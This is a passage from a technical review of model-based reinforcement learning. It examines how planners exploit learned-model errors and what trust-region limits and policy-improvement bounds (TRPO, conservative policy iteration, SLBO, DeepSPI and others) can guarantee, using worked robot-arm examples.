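These results are encouraging about where to look for errors, but they don't yet show that the planner improves. Bhamidipaty and colleagues replaced human judges with a program that had access to the true dynamics, and they measured the accuracy of transitions, not the real return of a policy optimised in the repaired model. RENEW also relies on its ensemble to decide what to query, so a mistake that all three copies make leads to few questions.

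### A planner that exploited its model very little

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, found little exploitation of model errors. Their planner, a form of model-predictive control, rolls out a trained policy in the model, makes five slightly different action sequences from the result, improves each with one gradient step, and chooses the best. They compared predicted and actual returns on a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright, using three training runs with ten test episodes each. The differences were small, even though this version of the planner had no penalty for uncertainty.

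They attribute the result to the short horizon of 15 steps and to replanning at every step. Both must help, but the planner's design also reduces selection error and distribution shift. It compares five candidates, whereas Tian and colleagues' planner drew 9,000 in a full search. If all candidates were equally good and their errors were independent with a standard deviation of 5, the highest-scoring of five would be overrated by about 6 and the highest-scoring of 9,000 by about 19. The five also start from the policy's own actions and move only one step away. The planner collected data throughout training, so the model had learned from the states that the planner's plans lead to. RENEW's maze models were trained on only 500 recorded transitions per copy, with no way to collect more.

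The finding is also compatible with the theorem that exploitation is almost unavoidable. Under that theorem, the model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but a modest search may not find such a pair, and the loss may not be large. A small gap between predicted and real return is weaker evidence against exploitation than it seems, because it covers only the policy that ran. Training on short rollouts can also make predictions too low, which might cancel errors that make them too high.

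Tian and colleagues ran the same models with and without replanning, and their results support this reading. On Wall, when the planner searched for only 10 rounds and then planned again from where the first plan had ended, it solved 88% of the problems despite the faulty data. Adding the check on actions raised this only to 89%. On the cube task, replanning raised success only from 64% to 70%, and adding the check raised it to 81%.

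Spieler and Behnke found larger errors on a harder problem, a simulated running dog with 38 controls. An existing planner that draws 512 sequences in each of eight rounds overestimated value early in training and underestimated it by the end. They also studied a second system, whose policy learns by imitating a planner of this kind. Episodes in which its five value networks disagreed more tended to have lower returns, so disagreement in the ensemble was a useful warning sign there.

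## Why does staying close to the current policy limit the damage?

An example with one number to choose shows how limiting the search helps. The arm gives the cup one push of strength u, and the true payoff is u − u²/2. The payoff rises to 0.5 at u = 1 and falls after that. So far the arm has only pushed with a strength of about 0.2, which gives data on the payoff (0.18) and the slope (0.8) there. Its model is the straight line through that point with that slope, 0.02 + 0.8u.

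The model's line keeps rising as the push increases, so a search over pushes up to 3 chooses 3. The model predicts a payoff of 2.42 there, but the actual payoff is −1.5. An alternative is to change the push by at most 0.3 at a time and refit the line after each push.

| Push | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | New payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 → 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.195 | 0.81 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
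| 0.8 → 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.015 | 0.25 | 0.495 |

Shortening the step reduces the line's error faster than it reduces the predicted gain, even though the line itself is no better a model than before. After a step of length d, the error is d²/2 and the predicted gain is the slope times d, so halving the step halves the predicted gain and cuts the error to a quarter. A short enough uphill step therefore always raises the payoff, as long as the slope isn't zero. From u = 0.2, any increase of less than 1.6 would have raised the payoff. The unrestricted search increased u by 2.8, where the error of 3.92 is larger than the predicted gain.

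The error is 0.045 in every row of the table, which is small next to a predicted gain of 0.24 but cancels three quarters of a predicted gain of 0.06. The step should be shortened when the ratio of actual to predicted gain falls. Another step of 0.3 would take the arm from 1.1 back to 0.8 and lower the payoff, while a step of 0.075 takes it to 1.025 and a payoff of 0.4997.

### The ratio test

Numerical optimisation has long used this ratio to set the size of a trust region. Rieussec and Bastin (2026), in *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I*, trace the approach to Levenberg and Marquardt. A common rule, from the textbook chapter *Trust-Region Methods*, cuts the limit to a quarter of its value when the ratio is below 1/4 and doubles it when the ratio is above 3/4 and the step reached the edge of the region. Otherwise the limit stays the same. The rule also rejects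 any step with a negative ratio. With this rule the arm would have doubled its limit after the first push and reached 1.1 in two steps instead of three.

A policy's ratio is its true gain in J divided by its predicted gain in Ĵ. The model predicted that the fast swing would raise the return by 32. If the swing succeeds seven times in ten, the true gain is 17 and the ratio is 0.53. If it succeeds four times in ten, the return falls by 7 and the ratio is −0.22. Computing the ratio requires running the new policy on the real arm, so we can use the test to reverse a bad step but not to prevent it.

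A low ratio can also occur because the model is poor even close to the current policy, which can happen when an optimiser builds it from samples. The theory therefore requires a "fully linear" model. Rieussec and Bastin define this as a model whose error within the region is at most a constant times the square of the radius for the predicted value, and at most a constant times the radius for the slope. *On Complexity of Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods* (2025) notes that the radius then limits both the step and the model's inaccuracy. If a step fails and the model isn't fully linear, the algorithm in *Powell-Style Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization with Complexity Guarantees* (2026) rejects the step but keeps the radius, and improves the model first. For the arm, this would mean recording more tries near the current policy before deciding that the trust region is too large.

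### The exact gain from a new policy

To carry the argument over to policies, we need to know how J changes when the policy does. The performance difference lemma gives the change exactly, and Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove it in a few lines. Let V and A be the value and advantage under the current policy π. Written out in terms of the next state, s′, the advantage is

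A(s, a) = r + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

Now let the arm follow the new policy π′, and add up these advantages along the way, with the usual discounting:

(r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)) + γ(r₁ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)) + …

The term γV(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later value. Only the discounted rewards and −V(s₀) survive. Averaged over many rollouts of π′, the rewards come to J(π′). The average of V(s₀) is J(π), because both policies start from the same states. Therefore

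J(π′) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) × the average of A over the states and actions that π′ visits,

where the average discounts later visits.

In the earlier gripper example, a firm squeeze has an advantage of +10 and a gentle one −10. A policy that squeezes firmly nine times in ten has an average advantage of 8 in that state. If the gripper closes at step 20 and nothing else changes, the return rises by 0.99²⁰ × 8, or about 6.5.

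The difficulty is that the average runs over the states that the new policy visits, and the arm has data only from the current one. The usual remedy is to use the current policy's states instead:

L(π′) = J(π) + (1/(1−γ)) × the average of A over the states that π visits and the actions that π′ takes there

This surrogate, L, corresponds to the straight line in the pushing example. It is linear in the probabilities that π′ gives to each action. As Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, L has the same value and slope as J at the current policy. Like the line, it is accurate only nearby. This is because, according to *Safe Policy Iteration*, the current policy's action values are a good guide to another policy's performance if the two policies visit similar states, which similar policies do.

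### How far the visited states drift

If the new policy differs from the current one by at most α in total variation in every state, the overlap argument behind Lobel and Parr's tight simulation lemma applies with α in place of ε_T/2. If we couple the two policies so that they agree as often as possible, the chance that they have not disagreed before step t is at least (1−α)ᵗ, so their state distributions at step t differ by at most 1 − (1−α)ᵗ in total variation.

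In the worst case, changing the policy by 1% shifts the arm's future as much as a model error of 0.02 distorts the prediction of it.

Averaged over time with discounting, the states visited by the new and current policies differ by at most γα/(1 − γ(1−α)). At γ = 0.99, that is 9% for α = 0.001, 50% for α = 0.01 and 91% for α = 0.1. These are worst-case figures, for an arm that a single unusual motor command sends somewhere the current policy never goes, and that never comes back. An arm that steadies itself after a small disturbance drifts far less.

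Limiting the drift also limits how much of its time the new policy can spend where a locally accurate model has no data. If the current policy makes fast swings 0.1% of the time, a policy within α = 0.001 of it makes them at most about 9.1% of the time.

Limiting the drift doesn't require a small change in every state. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove that the drift is at most γ/(1−γ) times the average total variation over the states that the current policy visits. If a new policy behaves quite differently in one rare state (say, with the cup upside down), the maximum change can be 1 while the average is 0.0001. The bound based on the average then limits the drift to about 1%, while the bound based on the maximum allows 99%.

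### A linear gain and a quadratic penalty

Kakade and Langford used the lemma to repair a weakness of greedy improvement. Replacing the policy outright with one that looks better can make it much worse, because the advantages are only estimates and the visited states change. Their method, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way. It finds a policy π′ whose actions have a high average advantage in the states that π visits, and mixes the two:

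π_new = (1−α)π + απ′

At each step, the arm follows the old policy with probability 1−α and the proposed one with probability α. If 𝔸 is the average advantage of π′ in the states that π visits, and ε the largest absolute average advantage of π′ in any single state, then

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ (α/(1−γ)) × (𝔸 − 2αγε/(1−γ(1−α)))

For small α, the gain is proportional to α and the penalty to α². So if 𝔸 is positive, a mixture with a small enough α is certain to improve the return, even if π′ chooses worse actions in a few states.

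Few practical policies are mixtures. Neural networks change all their probabilities at once, so Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any new policy within total variation α of the current one in every state:

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4εγα²/(1−γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, which is one reason why the constant is larger.

The square comes from counting disagreements. The current policy's average advantage is zero in every state, by definition. A policy that chooses differently at most a fraction α of the time can therefore have an average advantage of at most 2αε. The surrogate counts the first disagreement correctly, because until then the arm is where the current policy would have taken it. An error at step t needs an earlier disagreement, which has a probability of at most 1 − (1−α)ᵗ, and the error is then at most 4αε. Adding up over all steps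 gives

4αε × (1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−α))) ≤ 4εγα²/(1−γ)²

One factor of α is for a disagreement now, and the other for a disagreement earlier.

If γ is 0.99, no advantage exceeds 10, and the arm mixes in a policy with an average advantage of 2 at weight α, the surrogate gain is 200α and the penalty is 396,000α².

| Change of policy, α | Surrogate gain | Penalty | Guaranteed change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
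| 0.01 | 2 | 39.6 | −37.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.396 | −0.196 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.004 | +0.016 |

At α = 0 the lower bound equals the current return. A policy that raises the bound above this value must also raise the true return, so repeating the step never makes the policy worse. Schulman and colleagues prove this for exact advantages. If the advantages come from a learned model, the bound needs extra terms for the model's error.

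### From the theorem to a usable step

The best α in this example is about 0.00025, which guarantees a gain of 0.025 per update. At that rate, raising the return from 40 to 60 would take about 800 updates, even if the advantage never shrank. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty in their theorem makes the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), replaces the penalty with a hard limit on the KL divergence, averaged over visited states, and maximises the surrogate within that limit. They set the limit to 0.01 in all their robot experiments. ME-TRPO runs TRPO inside its learned models.

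A smaller penalty would also allow longer steps, but *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that no single penalty weight works well across problems, or even throughout one problem. Schulman and colleagues had tested a version with a fixed penalty weight on simulated robots. Tuned for the best final performance, this version did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward. With the KL limit, the same kind of update solved all four tasks. They also shortened each step as needed until the surrogate improved and the KL limit held. Without this check, the algorithm occasionally took a large step that ruined the policy.

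These steps are far outside what the theorem covers. By Pinsker's inequality, an average KL of 0.01 allows an average total variation of up to 0.07, about 280 times the best α in the example. If the new policy's average advantage reaches 1 in some state, Achiam and colleagues' bound at γ = 0.99 allows such a step to lose 1,400 in return, although the return can be at most 100. The theorem explains why a limit should help and which quantities it should control, but the evidence that 0.01 is a good limit comes from experiments.

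### Which distance to limit

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the improvement bound holds whichever policy comes first in the KL divergence, because Pinsker's inequality applies to either order. But the order matters a lot when the search relies on a model that is accurate only near the current policy.

Suppose the arm could also throw the cup, which it has never done. The current policy squeezes firmly or gently with probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and a new policy squeezes firmly 45% of the time, gently 45% of the time, and throws the other 10%. The total variation distance is 0.1. KL(current‖new) is also about 0.1, since it averages only over actions that the current policy takes, and throwing isn't among them. But KL(new‖current) is infinite, because the new policy sometimes throws and the current policy never does. Of the three measures, only KL(new‖current)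 rules out throwing altogether when it is kept below a finite limit. This matters because the model has no data on throws.

With continuous motor commands, policies are usually normal distributions, which give every command some probability. Total variation and KL divergence still behave very differently. A policy that follows the current one 99% of the time, and shifts its mean by five standard deviations the other 1%, has a total variation of 0.01 from it. Increasing the shift to ten standard deviations leaves this at 0.01, while KL(new‖current) rises from about 0.07 to about 0.44. Total variation measures how often the new policy acts differently, while KL(new‖current) also depends on how unlikely those commands are under the current policy.

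Many authors use one measure of policy change in their proofs and another in their computations. *Dual Policy Iteration* (Sun, Gordon and colleagues, 2018) states its trust region in total variation but limits KL(new‖current) when searching in the learned model. TRPO puts the current policy first, which is fine when the advantages come from real rollouts but gives weaker protection in a learned model. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (Montgomery and Levine, 2016) puts the new policy first and limits the divergence between whole trajectories. Montgomery and Levine explain that the linear dynamics they fit are not valid outside a small region around the current controller.

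None of these measures on actions guarantees that the policy stays in familiar states. Many slightly harder squeezes in a row, each ordinary on its own, can leave the cup somewhere it has never been. Only the drift bound limits this, and it is loose over long horizons.

### The price of small steps

These methods are stable, but Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal (2021) object that the same properties make them slow and wasteful of data. Each update is small and needs new data from the latest policy, so old data go unused. The guarantees for conservative policy iteration support this objection. If the step that proposes π′ can fall short of the best average advantage by up to 1 (at γ = 0.99), Kakade and Langford's bound on the number of updates is 720,000, though it does not depend on the number of states.

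Small steps can also leave the search at a policy that isn't the best one. Suppose a post stands in front of the shelf, and the arm goes round it on the left although the right-hand way is shorter. If the arm moves a little to the right and then follows its current policy, it swings back to the left and loses time. Moving right therefore has a negative advantage, and so does every other single change, so the search stops. Classical trust-region methods have the same limitation, since Rieussec and Bastin prove convergence to a point where the slope is zero, which may not be the best point overall.

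A model helps answer the objection about speed because it can find a better policy within the same trust region. TRPO and conservative policy iteration consider only what happens if the arm deviates from its current policy once and then follows it again, whereas a search in a model can account for deviations at every step. Sun and colleagues show that their bound on the improvement per update has an additional term for this, equal to the gain of the best policy in the region. On ten randomly generated environments with 1,000 states and five actions each, their method needed fewer real episodes than conservative policy iteration, though each update took longer to compute. The same held against a version of TRPO on simulated control tasks. A model can also learn from old recordings, as ME-TRPO's networks do. The trust region can also grow, because the ratio test widens it while the model's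 predictions remain accurate.

A local model doesn't help much with the post, because it has no data from the right-hand side. Kakade and Langford change where the arm starts. If some tries begin on the right of the post, continuing to the right has a positive advantage there, and the policy improves in those states. Their value then rises, until moving right from the usual starting point also has a positive advantage. In their analysis, how far the final policy can fall short of the best one depends on the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often the final policy visits it from the chosen starting states. Starting from a wide range of states keeps this ratio small.

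That works only if someone can place the arm and the cup anywhere, which is easy in a simulator but often slow or impossible on a real machine. Otherwise, the agent can take far too long to reach the goal. Kakade and Langford describe a row of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. An agent choosing at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to get there, and until it does, it has no evidence that any change of policy would help.

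## When is the planned policy guaranteed to beat the current one?

The penalty that Schulman and colleagues derived, 4εγα²/(1−γ)², assumes exact advantages. When a robot arm plans with a learned model, the guarantee must also account for the model's errors, and the guaranteed return must exceed J(π), the current policy's return, which is known from experience. For example, if the current policy's return is 40, a guarantee that the new policy's return is at least 35 does not show that the new policy is better.

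### The best policy in the region, minus a penalty

Sun and colleagues analyse a planner that fits a model to the current policy's data and then returns the policy π′ with the highest predicted return in a trust region. The region contains every policy whose total variation distance from π, averaged over the states that π visits, is at most α. Let Δ(α) be the true gain of the best policy in the region, and let δ be the model's average total variation error on the current policy's own data. Their Theorem 3.1 is

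J(π′) ≥ J(π) + Δ(α) − O(γδ/(1−γ) + γα/(1−γ)²),

where O stands for unstated constant factors.

The proof starts from the argument that the model's best policy is worse than the truly best one by at most the sum of the model's errors on the two policies. Sun and colleagues use a version from Ross and Bagnell's *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) that averages the error over only the states and actions the two policies visit. Both policies are within α of the one that collected the data, so their visits differ from the recorded ones by an amount proportional to α/(1−γ). For that part, the proof assumes that the model is completely wrong.

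As the region gets smaller, the gain Δ(α) and the α term of the penalty both shrink in proportion to α. Whether the gain exceeds the penalty therefore depends on the hidden constants, whereas with Schulman and colleagues' quadratic penalty it was enough to make the region smaller.

The appendix of the paper gives the penalty as γδ/(1−γ) + 8γα/(1−γ)². This needs two corrections. The δ term should be twice as large, because the proof adds up absolute differences, which are twice the total variation. The proof's scale factor is also right only if returns are at most 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, Ross and Bagnell's factor is larger by 1/(1−γ), and the penalty becomes

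2γδ/(1−γ)² + 8γα/(1−γ)³

The α term in the penalty exceeds any possible gain once γ is above 1/9. A policy that acts differently a fraction α of the time can gain at most 1/(1−γ) from each different action, over roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, so the gain Δ(α) is at most α/(1−γ)². The α term is 8γ/(1−γ) times that limit, which is 792 times at γ = 0.99. Two steps of the proof are loose, but tightening them only lowers the 8 to a 2, so the term is still 198 times the limit at γ = 0.99.

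Better constants would not make a bound of this form useful. Suppose the cup lies on the floor and the current policy leaves it there, for a return of 0. The arm has never tried two other motions. One puts the cup on the shelf permanently and the other does nothing, but the model swaps their effects. The model is perfect on the recorded data, so δ = 0. The planner uses the useless motion as often as the region allows and earns 0, although the other motion would have gained Δ(α). Any valid penalty must therefore be at least Δ(α), even for a model with no error on the data. When α is far below 1−γ, Δ(α) is about 99% of the largest gain possible in any environment with γ = 0.99.

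The example works because a limit on total variation lets the new policy take actions that the current one never takes. A finite limit on KL(new‖current), which Sun and colleagues use in their actual search, would exclude both motions.

### A search over policies and models together

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, (a different team from the one behind the 2022 survey) prove that the policy never gets worse from one round to the next. Their theorem has four conditions:

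1. There is a penalty D, depending on the model and the new policy, such that J(π′) ≥ Ĵ(π′) − D for every policy in the trust region.
2. D is zero if the model is exactly right.
3. The class of models that the search considers contains the real environment.
4. The search finds the pair of policy and model with the highest value of Ĵ − D.

One of the candidate pairs consists of the current policy π and the true model, and its score is J(π) − 0 = J(π). The highest-scoring pair therefore scores at least J(π), and by the first condition the real return of its policy π′ is at least that score. So J(π′) ≥ J(π). The returns also converge to the return of a local maximum, a policy such that no nearby policy has a higher return.

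Suppose the arm instead fits one model and then searches only over policies, as most methods do. The model predicts 42 for the current policy, whose true return is 40, and D is 10. The current policy then scores 32, so the search may prefer a policy that scores 35. That policy's real return is at least 35, which could be up to 5 below the current policy's. Searching over models too avoids this, because the true model gives the current policy its full 40. The proof requires that some model in the class match the real arm exactly, and Luo and colleagues list removing this assumption as an open question.

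The joint search is optimistic: among the models with a small penalty, it favours the one that predicts the highest return. This sends the arm to places where the data don't yet rule out a good result. In the paper's experiments, this optimism could make the optimisation unstable and generally didn't help. The practical algorithm, Stochastic Lower Bound Optimization (SLBO), leaves out the optimism and also drops the limit on the distance from the current policy. It alternates between short bursts of model fitting and of TRPO inside the model. On five simulated robots, SLBO after one million real steps matched or beat model-free TRPO after eight million. These results are good evidence for the algorithm but hardly any for the theorem, because SLBO meets neither the fourth condition nor the requirement that policies stay in the region.

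Their theory does offer a reason why dropping the limit might work. One of their penalties is

D = κ × (average one-step value error) + κ² × (policy change) × (largest one-step value error),

with κ = γ/(1−γ). The policy change is the average square root of the KL divergence, and the average error is over states that the current policy visits. The second term multiplies the change of policy by the model's error, so an accurate model allows a large change. The surrogate L in TRPO offers no such exchange, because its error depends on the change of policy alone.

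At γ = 0.99, though, κ² is 9,801. If the average error is 0.01, the largest error is 1 and the policy change is 0.1 (a KL divergence of 0.01), D is about 1 + 980. Bringing the second term below 1 would take a policy change of 0.0001 or a largest error of 0.001. Nobody can determine the largest error from the recordings, since it may occur in a state the arm has never visited.

### A penalty that no policy can overcome

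Janner and colleagues bound the return of a new policy without asking for the true model or a joint search. Here α is the largest total variation between the two policies in any state, and δ is the model's average error on the current policy's data at the worst time step. Their Theorem 4.1 is

J(π′) ≥ Ĵ(π′) − C, with C = 2γ(δ + 2α)/(1−γ)² + 4α/(1−γ)

A policy that improves the predicted return by more than C must also improve the real return. However, a lemma in the same paper's appendix shows that no policy can improve the predicted return by that much.

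Their proof goes from Ĵ(π′) to J(π′) by way of the current policy's real return:

J(π′) − Ĵ(π′) = [J(π′) − J(π)] + [J(π) − Ĵ(π′)]

The lemma (B.3 in the paper) limits how far two returns can differ when the policies, the dynamics or both differ slightly. It bounds the size of the first bracket by

C₁ = 2γα/(1−γ)² + 2α/(1−γ)

and the size of the second by

C₂ = 2γ(δ + α)/(1−γ)² + 2α/(1−γ)

The penalty C is the sum of these two worst cases. But the limit on the second bracket holds in both directions, so the predicted return Ĵ(π′) can be at most J(π) + C₂. Subtracting C leaves a guaranteed return of at most

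J(π) + C₂ − (C₁ + C₂) = J(π) − C₁

Any change of policy makes C₁ positive, so the guaranteed return is always below what the arm already earns.

With γ = 0.99, α = 0.001 and δ = 0.0001, C₁ is 20 and C₂ is about 22. If an arm earns 40 under the current policy, the predicted return is at most 62. The theorem subtracts C₁ + C₂, or 42, so it guarantees at most 20. A sharper version of the lemma would shrink C₁ and C₂, but even the best guarantee would still fall short of J(π) by the new C₁.

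Measuring the improvement entirely inside the model doesn't help either. By the same lemma, applied to two policies in one model, the predicted gain is at most C₁, while moving away from the current policy adds 2C₁ to the penalty. The cautious algorithm that maximises Ĵ(π′) − C and keeps the current policy unless another scores higher will therefore never change policy.

Janner and colleagues acknowledge that when model error is high there may be no policy that improves by more than C, and that this kind of analysis can't necessarily justify using a model. The problem is not limited to high model error, because even with δ = 0 the guaranteed return is at most J(π) − C₁. Their practical method uses short rollouts instead of the long ones the theorem describes.

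Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Fine-tune the Model*, criticise such bounds for a different reason. The bounds compare real and predicted returns within one round, whereas the model also changes between rounds, and a large update to it can produce a worse policy. Zhang and colleagues bound the difference in real return between successive policies instead, and then drop the terms they consider minor. What remains is a positive constant times the average of

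(error of the old model) − (distance between the old and new models) − (error of the new model),

all in total variation. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality: going from the old model to reality by way of the new one can't be shorter than going directly. The expression is therefore never positive, and at best it shows that an update does no harm. One of the dropped terms is 2α/(1−γ)², for the change of policy, which at γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001 is 20.

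The remaining expression is still a sensible training objective. It favours a new model that is accurate without being needlessly far from the old one, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, simulated robots learned faster with it than with earlier model-based methods. As a guarantee, it is also indirect, because it uses the old model only to estimate the current policy's return, which the arm can measure by running that policy.

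### A condition that can hold

The bounds above are weak because their error terms cover the whole difference between two returns. The error term is smaller if we only check whether the new policy's actions are better than the current policy's in the states that the current policy visits.

Let the model propose a policy π′, and mix a share α of it into the current policy, as in conservative policy iteration. Let g be the average advantage that the model predicts for π′ in the states that π visits. Suppose that the model's Q-values under the current policy, for the actions that either policy takes there, are off by at most e. An advantage is the difference between the average Q of the proposed actions and that of the current ones, and each can be wrong by e, so the true average advantage is at least g − 2e. Putting this into the bound that Schulman and colleagues prove for exact advantages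 gives

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ (α/(1−γ)) × (g − 2e − 4εγα/(1−γ)),

where ε is still the largest absolute advantage of any action. Improvement is certain if

g > 2e + 4εγα/(1−γ)

The last term shrinks with α, so whenever g is larger than 2e, a small enough share works. The best share is half the one at which the guarantee runs out, and it guarantees a gain of (g − 2e)²/(16εγ). For γ = 0.99, g = 0.5 and ε = 2:

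| Error in Q-values, e | Margin, g − 2e | Best share, α | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.00032 | 0.0079 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.00019 | 0.0028 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.00006 | 0.0003 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | none | none |

With an error of 0.1, the arm may follow the proposed policy on about one step in 5,300, for a guaranteed gain of about 0.003 on a return of 40. Raising the return to 60 at that rate would take about 7,000 updates. Kakade and Langford's bound for mixtures has a constant of 2 instead of 4, which doubles the guaranteed gain to about 0.006, still small next to a return of 40.

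Even guaranteeing an error below 0.1 requires a very accurate model. Q-values can range from 0 to 100, and the simulation lemma guarantees an error below 0.1 only if the model's summed one-step error is under about 0.00002 in every state. For the gripper, the model's probability of dropping the cup must be correct to within one in 100,000.

The 2e in the condition is larger than necessary when the proposed policy π′ mostly agrees with the current policy π, because the model's errors cancel where the two policies choose alike. The exact allowance is 2e times the average total variation between π and π′. Suppose π′ differs only in squeezing firmly every time instead of half the time, and the gripper closes at step 20. That step has a weight of 0.01 × 0.99²⁰, or 0.0082, in the discounted average. A firm squeeze has an advantage of 10, so g is only 0.082, and the original condition would require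 e to be below 0.041. The average total variation is 0.0041, so the sharper condition only requires e to be below 10. The model rates a firm squeeze 20 above a gentle one, so errors smaller than 10 on each can't reverse their order.

### Wrong rankings don't shrink with the step

In the bottom row of the table, the model predicts an average advantage of 0.5, but the true one could be −0.1. In that case, mixing in any share α of the proposed policy lowers the return, to first order by 0.1 × α/(1−γ). At α = 0.0002 the loss is about 0.002, and halving α halves the loss. A smaller region shrinks the quadratic term, which comes from the change in visited states, but it doesn't help if the model ranks the actions wrongly, because the comparison of g with 2e doesn't depend on α.

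When the arm pushed the cup with strength u, its straight-line model had the right slope at the current push, but here the slope can have the wrong sign. If it does, smaller steps still lower the return, only more slowly, and repeating the update with the same faulty model lowers it further.

A region can still reduce e if it excludes the actions that the model has the least data on. Mixing doesn't exclude them, because throwing the cup is just as untested when the proposed policy's share of the mixture is 0.0002 as when it is 1. Limiting the ratio between each action's new and old probabilities does, because an action with zero probability under the current policy must then have zero probability under the new one.

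### Using only the current policy's data

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, build a guarantee on such a limit. Let R be the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action in any state. For R below 1/γ, they prove that

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π) − ζ,

where ζ is proportional to the model's average reward and transition errors on the current policy's own data. If those errors are zero, ζ is zero and any predicted gain is real. Neither Sun and colleagues' penalty nor C has this property, because both charge for the change of policy even when the model is perfect. In the example with the two untried motions, the limit on R forbids both.

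Over t steps, the new policy can make a sequence of actions at most Rᵗ times as likely as the current policy does, while discounting reduces the weight of step t to γᵗ. The product (γR)ᵗ has a finite sum over t only if γR < 1, which gives the condition R < 1/γ. This condition limits how common a model error that is rare in the current policy's data can become under the new policy.

At γ = 0.99, 1/γ is about 1.0101, so no action's probability may rise by more than about 1% of its current value. A policy that squeezes firmly half the time could raise that probability to 50.5%. The limit is looser for shorter horizons, reaching 11% at γ = 0.9.

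The penalty is still steep. It is

ζ = T × (L_R/γ + K × L_P) × (1/(1/R − γ) + 1/(1−γ)),

where T is the average length of an episode, L_R and L_P are the average reward and transition errors, and K limits how much a misplaced next state can change the value. Suppose that episodes last 100 steps, the rewards are exact, the model has a finite set of internal states (which makes K equal to 200), and R is 1.005. Then ζ is about six million times L_P. If the average absolute advantage is 1, a policy within this limit can gain about 0.5. To certify that gain, the model may misplace less than one part in twelve million of the probability at each step.

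Delgrange and colleagues don't strictly enforce the limit in their algorithm, DeepSPI. They use the objective of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a set range. PPO's usual setting of 0.2 allows about twenty times more change than the theorem does at γ = 0.99. DeepSPI also subtracts the model's errors from the advantages, so that the update depends on both. On randomised versions of 57 Atari games, DeepSPI scored higher than both plain PPO and PPO with the same model losses added separately.

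However, DeepSPI learns its policy from real experience and uses the model only to improve the network's internal representation of the game. To see whether the model was good enough to plan with, Delgrange and colleagues also trained a policy on imagined rollouts. This simpler variant made progress in several games. Of their experiments, only this one resembles the situation in the theorem, and they didn't check whether individual updates improved the policy.

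### A guarantee for the whole sequence

All these results concern whether one planned policy can be guaranteed to be better than the current one before anyone has run it. Ross and Bagnell show that a weaker guarantee is much easier to obtain. They first analyse a planner that fits its model once, to data from a fixed source such as the current policy. Its guarantee contains a coverage constant, like the bound of Dann and colleagues. If the planned policy goes somewhere the current one never goes, that constant is infinite and the new policy can be arbitrarily worse. They also construct cases in which the bound holds exactly, so a better proof can't remove the constant.

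Their alternative draws half of each round's data from the fixed source and half from running the latest planned policy, fits the model to everything collected so far, and plans again. For any comparison policy, the best policy found in this way earns at least the comparison policy's return, minus the planner's average shortfall in the model, minus

c × (γ/(1−γ)²) × (average summed model error),

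where c is the largest factor by which the comparison policy visits a state and action more often than the fixed source does. The constant for the planned policies has gone, because the model has now learned from the states they visit.

If the fixed source is the current policy and the comparison is also with the current policy, c is 1. With γ = 0.99, perfect planning and an average summed error of 0.0001, the best policy in the sequence is then at most 1 worse than the current one. Guaranteeing a result close to that of a much better policy requires a fixed source that also covers that policy's movements. If fast swings are a hundred times as common under the better policy as in the data, c is at least 100, and the same model error could leave the result 99 worse than that policy's.

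The average return over the sequence satisfies the same bound, but a single policy within it may perform very badly, so engineers must be able to tolerate some failures. They can, however, measure the relevant model error, because it is the error on data they have collected. If the planned policies stay bad, no model in the class fits those data well, and the engineers need a richer class of models.

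Ross and Bagnell tested both approaches on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. For hovering, they tried three fixed sources of data: noisy states and actions along the desired path, an expert controller, and the expert with added noise. Given enough rounds, the repeated method learned to hover well with all three, while fitting the model only to data from the fixed source worked with just one of them. The repeated method eventually hovered better than the expert, whose controller came from a linear approximation that was less accurate in the states that noise and delay pushed the helicopter into.

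### Why practical regions are far larger

TRPO's usual limit allows a policy change more than 350 times as large as the best share in the example with e = 0.1. Yet Achiam and colleagues observe that, in practice, trust-region methods usually improve the policy at every step. This is consistent with the theorems, because they assume worst cases that often don't occur.

The assumption that weakens these guarantees most is that one unusual action changes everything that follows. If the arm instead recovers from any deviation within five steps, the chance that it is in an unusual state at a given moment is at most 5α, however long the task, and the factor γ/(1−γ) = 99 in the comparative condition becomes 5. With the same g, e and ε, the best share rises from 0.00019 to 0.00375, and the guaranteed gain from 0.003 to 0.056. The step is still small, but it is about twenty times larger, and only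 the assumption about the arm's stability has changed.

The theorems also assume that the model is useless wherever the current policy hasn't been. Janner and colleagues trained models on one policy's data and measured their error on later policies without retraining. The error rose as the policies moved away from the original, but more slowly for models trained on more data. Luo and colleagues also say they could drop their limit on the policy because the model stayed accurate in a reasonable neighbourhood of the current one.

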